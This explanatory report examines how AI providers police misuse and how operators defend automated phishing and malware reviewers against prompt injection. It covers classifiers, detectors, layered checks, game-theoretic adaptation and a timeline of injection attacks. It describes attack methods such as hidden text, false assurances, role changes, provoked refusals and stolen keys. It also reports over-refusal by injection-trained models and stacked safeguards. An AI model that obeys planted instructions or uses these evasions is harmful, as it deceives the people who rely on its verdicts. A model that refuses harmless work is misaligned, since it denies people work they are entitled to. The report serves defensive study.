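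The next step is to review the whole account. Investigators can compare requests from different sessions, along with their timing, payment details and network connections, and link accounts that seem to belong to the same operation. A provider can then discover that twenty harmless-looking programming tasks belong to one piece of malware. This review requires the provider to keep records, but some business customers have agreements that it will retain none of their data. The biology platform used such an agreement to hide the content of its requests.

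Attackers also try to disguise who is using an account. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking hacktivist searched public software packages for other people's access keys and ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist used several keys in turn, mixing the hostile requests with the real owners' traffic. Google describes a Chinese group, UNC5673, that used software to pool accounts at several AI companies. Pooling may spread one person's work across many accounts, each of which may also serve other people.

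If investigators conclude that a customer has broken the rules, the provider bans the customer's accounts, but the effect depends on how easily the customer can replace them. The developers of the biology platform regained access within days and were soon using subscriptions under new identities. Google found another Chinese group, UNC6201, trying to use a program that automatically registers premium accounts, passes the phone and robot checks, and immediately cancels the subscriptions.

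A ban can still be useful if the provider learns from it. Anthropic and Google both use their investigations to improve detection, and investigators may recognize a banned customer's next account by a connection or pattern of requests they have seen before. Providers also exchange information, because an attacker may use several companies' models for different parts of one job. The dating-app studio, for instance, used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model to edit photographs.

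For the most sensitive uses, a provider can require proof of identity before granting access, because the model can't determine who a customer is from the conversation. The disadvantages of this check are clearest in the dispute over security researchers, discussed below.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one kind of misuse classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a constitution that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used this list to write thousands of example requests and answers, including many in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained one classifier on these examples to check requests and another to check answers. The second classifier checks each answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

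The researchers first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A revised version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's, a difference that could be due to chance, and it needed 23.7% more computing power.

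In a public contest in February 2025, four people got past the revised version at all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the original Constitutional Classifiers. Attackers had learned to hide a forbidden question in scattered pieces of text and have the model reassemble it, or to make the model disguise its answer. Checking the request and the answer separately could miss both tricks, so the new classifier reads the two together. To save computing power, a check based on the main model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation.

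The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about 1% more computing, both large improvements on the earlier version. At that refusal rate, a service with ten million harmless exchanges a day would still wrongly refuse about 5,000 of them. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. How the two versions compare on security is less certain because they faced different attackers and tests.

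A classifier that reads a whole conversation helps against a request split across its messages, but does nothing about a job split across several accounts. It can also enforce only the categories its developers chose. Anthropic reports that its biology classifiers kept a researcher from using its stronger models to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher spent weeks with two weaker models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. But two other researchers redesigned venoms and toxins with little interference, because the classifiers were meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons.

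### The dispute over security researchers

Someone testing a bank's defences asks many of the same questions as someone who wants to rob it. Both need to know how a vulnerability works and whether an exploit succeeds. If a model refuses to help either of them, it protects the bank from the robber but makes the bank's weaknesses harder to find and repair. Security professionals have another reason to object to refusals, because criminals can lie about their purpose or use another model, while an honest employee may have to accept the refusal.

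Providers have a serious argument for limiting how much their models help security testers. GTG-1002 posed as a security tester because this made dangerous requests look normal. If a model gave testers everything they asked for, anyone could get the same help by claiming to be one.

In the invented phishing example, the provider found that 100 criminals and only eight honest customers had asked for all three pieces. If another 500 honest customers needed all three to run authorised phishing tests for employers, the provider would flag about 608 accounts, and the share belonging to criminals would fall from 93% to 16%. Banning every flagged account would then shut out about five honest customers for each criminal.

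One compromise is vetted access, which gives approved customers a less restricted model. The provider might check a tester's identity, employer and permission to test particular systems, and keep records of the work. Anthropic concludes that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify intent in technical work with both good and harmful uses.

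However, verifying a person's identity doesn't establish their intentions. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they meant harm. An identity check would have confirmed their profession, but the provider would still have had to decide whether to trust their institutions and projects. In the cyber cases, one extortionist claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting vulnerabilities to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Checking for a record of legitimate work would not have excluded this customer.

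Vetting also favours people with recognised employers over independent researchers and students, who may have a good reason to study malware but no institution to vouch for them. Approved accounts are also valuable to criminals, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Despite these problems, vetting is easier to justify for work that could cause a pandemic than for routine security questions, where it would burden many more honest people and the answer is often available elsewhere.

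### Open-weight models

All the provider's measures depend on the customer using the provider's computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A criminal can then run the model on a private machine, where no company reads the requests or can close an account. The model may still refuse, because its refusal training is part of the weights, but the criminal can retrain it to stop refusing or try again as often as necessary.

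A provider's ban may come too late once a customer has software that runs locally. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to help build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not shut down the surveillance, because the platform used models that ran on local computers. A Chinese military researcher likewise connected targeting software built with Claude to a model on an internal network.

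OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models, but the two influence campaigns OpenAI described in June had used ChatGPT. OpenAI does not know why. Using ChatGPT had at least one disadvantage for the campaigns, because OpenAI could read their instructions and close their accounts.

Many attackers still use the providers' models, and they steal keys, buy access from resellers and register accounts in bulk to do so. This suggests that they expect better results than their own models would give. The Japanese report by @IT describes a tool called Xanthorox, which criminals had advertised as a custom AI for making malware and phishing emails, but Google found that it combined Gemini and other commercial models with open-source software.

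A provider that blocks a criminal can therefore deny them only the advantage its models have over the best open-weight ones. That advantage may already be negligible for a simple phishing email, but for a long intrusion or advanced biological research it may be large enough to justify the effort of blocking access. Each stronger open-weight release reduces the advantage, and a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

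## Defences and what each one stops

An operator can act at several points before the parcel email is delivered. Software can clean the text before the model reads it, and the prompt can mark which words came from the sender. The model's developer may have trained it to ignore planted instructions, and a second model can search for them. After the model gives a verdict, the operator can compare it with other evidence, check its format, limit its consequences and ask a person to review it.

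### Cleaning the input

The operator can start by deleting text that the employee would never see. Software works out the size, colour and position of each piece of text, as a mail program would, and passes on only what is legible. *enclawed* (2026) describes a security framework for AI assistants that removes characters that have no width or reverse the direction of the text, and replaces control characters with a visible symbol.

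This kind of cleaning would have removed the newsletter and the romance scene from the emails that Sublime Security found. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a study of instructions planted on social websites, reports that models followed fewer of these instructions after software removed hidden text and normalised the characters.

Cleaning can also destroy useful material. Some zero-width characters have legitimate uses, and hidden text is itself a sign of fraud, so the cleaning software should report what it deleted. Partial cleaning may be worse than none, because software that strips the markup but keeps the hidden words removes clues about where those words appeared on the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of these instructions when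 given the page as plain text, and fewer when the page kept its structure.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) keep all the untrusted text but convert it into an image, in black on a white background. They leave the operator's instructions as typed text. Developers train models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples, so a model may read words in an image correctly without obeying them. When the researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, the models followed the typed one between 2 and 300 times as often.

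The researchers then attacked the defence with two search programs and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on it. In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, the simulated office described earlier, the attacks' success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 97.6% with typed text to 9.5% with images. For GPT-5.4 mini it fell from 83.3% to 31.0%. The defence also made both models solve 9 to 10 percentage points fewer programming tasks, where exact characters matter, although a third model did as well as before.

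This protection depends on how models are currently trained. The gap shrank when Zhang and colleagues trained a model on harmless instructions in images. The method also does nothing against attacks that arrive as images, and it probably does little against false assurances, because a model may believe them without following any instruction.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking leaves the sender's words in the prompt and labels them as untrusted. Koide and colleagues put the source code of a suspected phishing page between two marker lines containing an identifier that software generates at random for each page. They instruct the model to treat everything between those lines as data and to ignore any other markers inside. An attacker can't predict the identifier, so imitation markers like those in the Gaslight malware would not match the real ones.

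Marking adds a few hundred tokens per item. Its weakness is that no software enforces the boundary. A code parser rejects a marker with one wrong character, but a language model may accept one that looks similar. Ye and colleagues found that models partly infer the source of a text from its style, so a convincing imitation can work even with the wrong identifier. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, marking made adaptive attacks on one model succeed less often but did not stop them.

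Marking doesn't make a false statement less believable either. Koide and colleagues therefore also told the model to disregard claims that a page was a demonstration, a lesson or a research project. Such a warning helps only against lies the operator has thought of.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give the operator's instructions priority. One method, StruQ, reserves special markers for instructions and for data, then trains the model on examples in which the data contains commands it should ignore. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, one that follows the operator and one that follows an injected command, to make the first kind more likely. Either method adds almost nothing to the operator's cost per email.

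Training of this general kind probably explains why many models now ignore blunt commands such as Skynet's. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still defeated StruQ and a version of SecAlign. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) gives a reason to expect this. The researchers tested whether the trained models recognise malicious intent or only features that attacks in the training data happened to share.

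In those examples, the attack usually came after the legitimate task. The researchers therefore put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. The table gives the results for MMLU, a set of questions from many academic subjects.

| Model | Training against injection | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
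| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The trainers wanted the models to be somewhat suspicious of a second task, because an injection also looks like an extra task. But these questions were harmless, and the models had learned to refuse them largely because of their position. If an operator puts several emails into one prompt, a model could fail to give verdicts on the later ones for the same reason. An attacker can also exploit this training by writing text that lacks the features the model has learned to reject.

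Li and colleagues used Llama 3 and Mistral, which are old, open models, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about the newest commercial ones. Accuracy on harmless exam questions also fell after the training. They claim that the training harms performance on unfamiliar topics, but they did not compare these with familiar ones, so it could harm performance in general.

### Separate injection detectors

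An operator can also have a separate program look for injections before the main model reads the email. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) describes the common designs. Some detectors are small models trained on labelled examples. Others use a general language model instructed to act as a security analyst, or compare the text with a library of known attacks. Another method puts a secret "canary" word in the operator's instructions and raises an alarm if the word appears in the model's answer. This can reveal a leak of the instructions, but it doesn't catch an attack that makes the model wrongly call an email harmless, because that answer doesn't contain the canary word.

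Detectors also learn surface features. Li and colleagues took 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Removing those words cut the share that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 rejected from 11.5% to 1.7%, and the share that ProtectAI v2 rejected from 53.9% to 23.8%. A third detector, from deepset, rejected 87.6% of the prompts with the words and 86.7% without them, so its false alarms mostly had other causes. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 50 percentage points from a single word, is less reliable because it comes from comparing two different sets of prompts.

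*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), the most useful recent comparison, tests 15 detectors on three benchmarks. Two of them, AgentDojo and the customer service simulation τ-bench, supply material that tools return to agents. The third, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. The first column of figures below shows how many AgentDojo tasks would have triggered at least one false alarm at the detector's normal setting. For the other columns, Liu adjusted each detector to a false positive rate of 1%.

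| Detector | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
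| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard misses nearly every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, though a buyer who looked only at the BIPIA benchmark would choose it. It also gave its highest possible danger score to a message that read, in full, "Password updated." Such false alarms may explain why the agent tested by Nasr and colleagues completed far fewer tasks with PIGuard.

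Liu traced PIGuard's good score to its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench inputs whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of those whose attack was not. It had learned to recognise whole BIPIA inputs, and training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the attacks from the three tests, but it did include tool output with planted instructions.

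An operator should therefore test detectors on the kind of material they will inspect. Even then, Liu's results are optimistic because they cover only fixed attacks. Detectors did worse in other comparisons. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), LLM Guard caught no real attacks at the same false positive rate when they were mixed with harmless text that used similar wording.

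A larger model does better, but not well enough to decide alone which pages to block. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages, with an injection in one page of each pair. They took most of the injections from real websites that a browser agent had visited. The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks in the pages' source code, but it flagged 14.3% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of the attacks and flagged 4.0% of the clean pages.

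A small detector that the team trained caught about 98%, with 1.4% false positives. Its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, so Liu's results are a reason to doubt that it would do as well elsewhere. The test also excludes some of the hardest cases, because three language models voted on which real pages contained an injection, and any injection that most of them missed was left out of the collection.

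Chen and colleagues found that some models detected an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. This supports using a separate detection step, even if the same model performs it. But a detector that looks for commands may miss a false assurance, because it contains no command.

### Checking the verdict against other evidence

The easiest way to expose a false assurance is to check it against facts the sender can't change. The mail system can look up how old the sender's domain is, whether the sender has written before, which web addresses the parcel company uses, and whether the security department has planned a phishing drill. The equivalent check for source code is a conventional analysis tool, which gave the best result in Thornton's experiment.

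These checks cost money because someone has to keep the records complete and current. They also fail when a criminal uses a genuine account or a respectable service. The emails that Scholten and Filar described led through a Google address, which a check of the domain alone would have accepted.

The attacker may also influence which record the software consults. Koide and colleagues use software that guesses the imitated brand from the page's title and metadata, then adds that brand's genuine domains to the prompt. Because the attacker writes the title and metadata, they could leave the brand's name out of both and still show its logo on the page. The lookup might then find nothing, and the model would have to rely on its own knowledge.

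### Validating the output

Ordinary software can check that a model's answer has the required fields, each with a permitted value, before acting on it. This stops attacks that aim to break the format. One message that Koide and colleagues tested told the model to answer as a police dog and bark instead of giving a true-or-false value. Their validator repairs small formatting errors and treats serious ones as a possible sign of manipulation.

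The check takes almost no time, but it protects the recipient only if the system holds back emails that fail it. It also can't detect a wrong verdict in the right format, which is what most attackers want.

### InjectDefuser tested on phishing pages

Koide and colleagues built InjectDefuser, which combines random markers and warnings, the list of genuine domains, and output validation. They tested it on the 2,000 imitation login pages described earlier. Their 25 messages used five techniques.

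| Technique | Messages | What the message does |
|---|---|---|
| False purpose | 5 | Claims that the page is for education, research or training |
| Changed role | 8 | Gives the model another role or weaker standards |
| Provoked refusal | 4 | Includes material likely to make the model or a filter refuse |
| Broken format | 5 | Asks for a different format, language or type of answer |
| Overload | 3 | Asks for very long or endless output |

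Each message appeared in eight places on the page: the title, the metadata description, a comment at the end of the page, a comment in a script, camouflaged text at the top, an invisible element, a transparent image and tiny text drawn in the footer.

Each model reviewed the pages with simple instructions, with detailed instructions from earlier research on phishing detection, and with InjectDefuser. The researchers then repeated the test on 25 real phishing sites, all of which every model had identified as phishing. They added messages using three of the techniques (false purpose, changed role and overload) in three kinds of place, which made 225 pages. The attack success rates in the table count refusals and unusable answers as successes.

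| Model | Imitation pages, simple | Imitation pages, detailed | Imitation pages, InjectDefuser | Real sites, simple | Real sites, detailed | Real sites, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |

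InjectDefuser gave the lowest attack success rate in every case. Detailed instructions alone were unreliable, and on the imitation pages they made Grok easier to deceive. With simple instructions, false claims about the page's purpose succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok.

GPT-5 with InjectDefuser had the best result on the imitation pages, failing on 5 of 2,000, but it failed on about 20 of the 225 real ones, or about 9%. The choice of techniques can't explain the difference. 1,280 of the imitation pages used the same three techniques as the real sites, and even if all five failures were among them, the failure rate would be only 0.4%. The imitation pages were easy to recognise as phishing because their addresses were made of random letters. The real sites may have had more plausible addresses, and their code was probably less tidy.

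The researchers also tested attacks that placed messages only in the web address. Compared with simple instructions, InjectDefuser reduced the attacks' success rate from 20.0% to zero against GPT-5, from 33.5% to 8.0% against Grok, and from 22.0% to 7.0% against Llama. Gemma resisted these attacks even with simple instructions.

The researchers tested the defence on 250 legitimate but little-known websites to see whether it merely made the models flag more pages of every kind. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.2% of them with InjectDefuser and 1.6% with simple instructions. Gemma's false positive rate rose from 6.5% to 25.2%, so part of its improvement probably came from labelling more pages as phishing. The defence added about three seconds and at least 573 tokens per page, and the extra tokens cost about $720 per million pages with GPT-5.

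Many attacks still succeeded against every model except GPT-5. Llama failed on almost half of the altered real sites. Koide and colleagues report results only for the whole system, so the contribution of each part is unknown. They did not test attackers who revise a message after a failure or combine several techniques across stages. They searched for real phishing sites that contained such injections and found no clear example, so the results measure what attackers could do, not how often they do it.

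### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

If an automated reviewer can also move emails or close alerts, the operator can split the work. One model reads the parcel email but has no tools. It fills in a form that offers fixed choices for each field, such as the type of email and the verdict. A second model or an ordinary program acts on the form and never sees the sender's words. A hidden instruction to forward the company's records can't be passed on, because the form has no field for it.

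Liu explains that CaMeL, a published design based on this principle, keeps untrusted data away from the component that plans an agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues note that such designs can sometimes give provable guarantees but take a lot of work to build and integrate. These designs also make an agent less flexible. This is a problem for an agent investigating a break-in, because it needs to choose its next step based on what it has just found, and the intruder may have written some of that.

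Separating the two models limits the damage an attacker can do by deceiving the first one. The protection weakens if the form the first model fills in has a free-text field, because a summary written there can carry the attacker's instruction to the second model. Even a strict form can't stop the attacker from deceiving the first model into choosing "harmless".

### Human review

People are immune to some of these attacks. A security employee who opens the parcel email doesn't see the hidden text, and a request to answer in another format won't confuse them. But the visible part of a phishing email is designed to deceive people, so a human reviewer should see both the email as displayed and the text the software removed.

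Staff time is the main cost, and the main weakness is that people usually see only the emails the model has flagged or failed to judge. An operator can also have them check a random sample of delivered mail. In the invented counts from the first section, the system delivered 9,799 emails as harmless, of which 8 were phishing. Someone who checks 50 delivered emails a day would find a phishing email about every 25 days. That is too slow to protect anyone directly, but over time the operator can use the results to estimate how much phishing the model misses, which isn't possible from the alerts alone.

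A system that sends many cases to people for review can also look more accurate than it is. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested models that decide whether to block an agent's proposed actions. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if sending one to a person counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure holds only if somebody reviews those cases and judges them correctly.

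### The arithmetic of layers

Operators combine defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of phishing emails, and the system blocks an email if either check flags it. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of the phishing emails that got past the first, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both checks miss the same emails, together they still miss 10%.

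Most pairs fall between these cases. For two checks that each miss a share p,

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

| Correlation | Both miss | Missed out of 1,000 phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

The middle row uses a correlation from Yang's experiment, which included 560 actions that a security system should block. Two language models each missed 10.5% of them. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% by itself. Combined with one of the models, it missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

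Choosing models from different companies helped little. A check's accuracy also didn't show by itself what the check would add. When Yang added more patterns to the fixed set, the set missed 20% fewer actions by the stricter count. But the added patterns caught nothing new that a group of three models had missed, so only the original patterns helped those groups.

Two language models often fail on the same items, partly because some items are hard for any reader. A phishing email with a plausible sender and an ordinary request contains few signs of fraud for either model to detect. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to shared difficulty, depending on the calculation method. Models also learn from much of the same public text by similar methods, so they can acquire the same mistaken associations.

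Research outside security supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

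An attack gives the two models another reason to make the same mistake, because both process the same payload. A false assurance that misleads one may also mislead the other. A check against a list of genuine domains is unaffected by the assurance, so it complements a language model better than a second language model would.

Yang's fixed checks missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, which their patterns did not target. The experiment also did not include attackers who adapt to the defence, and someone who knew the patterns could avoid them.

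Layers also add false alarms. If either of two checks can block an email and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail, together they flag up to 2%. The total is lower when both checks flag some of the same harmless emails. The increase can also be much larger, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found when it combined seven defences against jailbreaks. The strictest defence alone refused 39% of the harmless test prompts, and all seven together refused 83%.

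### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these defences. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers, the companies or authorities that develop a system or have it developed, must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit its weaknesses to change its behaviour or output. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err, which covers both planted instructions and false assurances.

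The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use. The high-risk list includes police systems that assess the reliability of evidence, the risk that someone will offend or become a victim, or a person's profile during an investigation. It also includes systems that border and migration authorities use to assess the risk a traveller poses or to help examine asylum and visa applications. Ordinary email filters and companies' advertisement checkers are not on the list. The preamble says that financial intelligence units' administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law should not count as high-risk police use.

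The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed these duties. It moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The listed uses include the systems of police and border authorities, which are therefore covered from December 2027.

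Article 15 requires no maximum attack success rate or particular test. Its effect on automated reviewers will depend on what regulators accept as "appropriate". A provider that tested only fixed attacks could report a rate near zero for a system that an adaptive attacker would defeat.

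## How attackers and automated enforcement adapt to each other

When an operator deploys a new defence, attackers change what they do. People who send fraudulent email notice which messages still bring in victims and send more like them. The operator studies the messages that got through and updates the filter, and the senders look for another gap. Game theorists call this a repeated game, because each side keeps making choices that depend on what the other did before.

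### The contest as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out what spammers and the owners of spam filters each gain and lose. The filter's owner gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, and may also have to pay for checks, such as looking up a sender's domain. The spammer gains when an email gets through but loses something with every change made to it, partly because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less.

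owner's payoff = average over all emails of (value of the verdict to the owner − cost of the checks)

spammer's payoff = average over all emails of (value of the verdict to the spammer − cost of the changes)

A spammer alters an email only if delivering it is worth more than the effort of the easiest change that gets it through. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for each delivered spam email and lost 1 for each added word, so adding more than about 20 words was not worthwhile. The filter's owner gained 1 point for every correct verdict, lost 1 for every spam email the filter missed, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate email it blocked.

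Dalvi and colleagues tested two filters on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. One was an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and the other took the spammer's likely changes into account. The table shows how many spam emails the filters missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate email was 10 points.

| Spammer's method | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
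|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Twenty well-chosen words got every spam email past the ordinary filter. The other filter recovered almost all of the loss by working backwards. For each email, it looked for spam that the spammer would have turned into exactly this text and added up the probabilities:

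P(email | spam, after changes) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals the spammer would turn into this email

The filter treats an email as suspicious if it passes as legitimate only narrowly, and only because of a few unusually innocent words, since a spammer with a limited budget would produce that kind of email.

These results depend on the filter knowing the spammer's costs and exact plan, and on the spammer not knowing that the filter had adapted. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls such shared knowledge unrealistic in security. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it unlikely in practice, but expected each side to make a rough guess at the other's position.

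The two sides then kept playing, with the spammer adding words in every round. The contest never settled, and the owner's payoff alternated between two values. The spammer began with the most innocent words. After retraining on spam that contained those words, the filter no longer counted them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. The words then became rare in spam, the next filter counted them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. Each filter was trained only on the latest round. An owner who kept old attacks in the training data might have avoided the cycle, but the experiment did not test this.

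### How earlier contests went

Real spam filtering has followed a similar course. Dalvi and colleagues recount that naive Bayes filters worked well until spammers inserted harmless words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. Developers adjusted the filters, and spammers found new tricks. More than twenty years later, spammers still pad their emails with harmless text.

Malware authors and analysts have had a similar contest over sandboxes, isolated computers where analysts run a suspicious program and watch what it does. Some authors made their programs look for signs of a sandbox, such as the name of a virtual machine, and behave harmlessly if they found any. Others made their programs wait until the analysis had probably ended. Sandbox developers then hid the signs and sped up the sandbox's clock so that the wait would end sooner.

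Neither side won that contest outright, but evasion had drawbacks for attackers. A program that searches for signs of a sandbox gives the analyst a reason to distrust it. If it refuses to run on any virtual machine, it also can't attack the real servers that many companies run on virtual machines. The Skynet malware included such a search alongside its instruction to language models.

### The moves from June 2025 to December 2026

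The sequence below separates observations from inferences about purpose. Most entries are attacks that a security company caught. The August 2026 entry is Underhill's report, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents.

| Date | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Skynet malware contained a blunt instruction to report no malware, which two OpenAI models ignored | The author was experimenting |
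| August 2025 | A phishing email contained hidden instructions to reason at great length | The sender wanted to delay or distract a reviewer |
| September 2025 | A false invoice contained an instruction and a ready-made favourable analysis | The sender thought an instruction alone might fail |
| December 2025 | A scam advertisement contained 24 injection attempts, including claims of earlier approval | The author was trying out several methods on advertisement reviewers |
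| March 2026 | A script on Cloudflare's network repeated assurances in several languages | The author hoped that repetition or rarer languages would help |
| May 2026 | Phishing emails contained a hidden newsletter and a hidden story, and the Gaslight malware contained false error messages | The senders wanted a harmless classification, and Gaslight's author wanted the analysis to stop |
| June 2026 | The Hades malware began with a request for weapons, and a phishing email imitated an AI assistant's reasoning | The attackers wanted a refusal in one case and misplaced trust in the other |
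| August 2026 | Underhill reported that criminals were developing injection tools | Less skilled criminals may soon use these methods |
| October 2026 | Phishing emails addressed the assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox | The senders were looking for a less protected model |
| December 2026 | Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent injections to customers' agents | More defenders may adopt the attackers' methods |

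None of these cases shows the same attacker changing a method after a failure. The sequence suggests that attackers moved from orders to assurances and then to distractions and false errors, but the dates show only when someone found or described each attack. Criminals may have used the methods earlier, and security companies may also have started looking for more kinds of hidden text.

The evidence of adaptation is better where attackers deal with a model directly. Customers whom Claude refused often reworded their requests, and the provider could read both versions. Defenders adapted too, as when Anthropic disabled the string that had always made Claude refuse. Planting the string no longer works, but operators who search for it can still detect attempts to use it.

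### How common the attacks are

Khodayari, Acharya and their colleagues made the best available estimate of how common injections are on the web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Of the 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as real instructions to AI systems, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found another 3,312 injections through two services that scan machines connected to the internet, but those searches targeted injections, so the results can't be used to estimate how common they are.

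Few of the instructions look like attempts to deceive a security reviewer. The table covers all 15,387 of them, and one instruction can count under several purposes.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system | 8,894 | A demand for random numbers or endless text |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | A ban on using the page for training |
| Identify automated visitors | 3,096 | A request to include a certain word in a form |
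| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | An order to ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | A request to recommend a product or cite the page |
| Steal data | 13 | A request for the operator's instructions or for secrets |

Site owners had placed about four-fifths of the Common Crawl instructions themselves, often to keep out automated visitors. Many had copied the same wording, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions. One template, which asks for the same text to be repeated endlessly, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts (separate sites or servers) in the whole collection. Almost as many hosts sent instructions through one particular hidden field, so a single operator or a shared settings file could account for half the hosts.

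The set of pages containing injections also changes slowly. Two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. Website owners who post a notice and leave it there are not repeatedly and quickly adapting to enforcement as spammers do.

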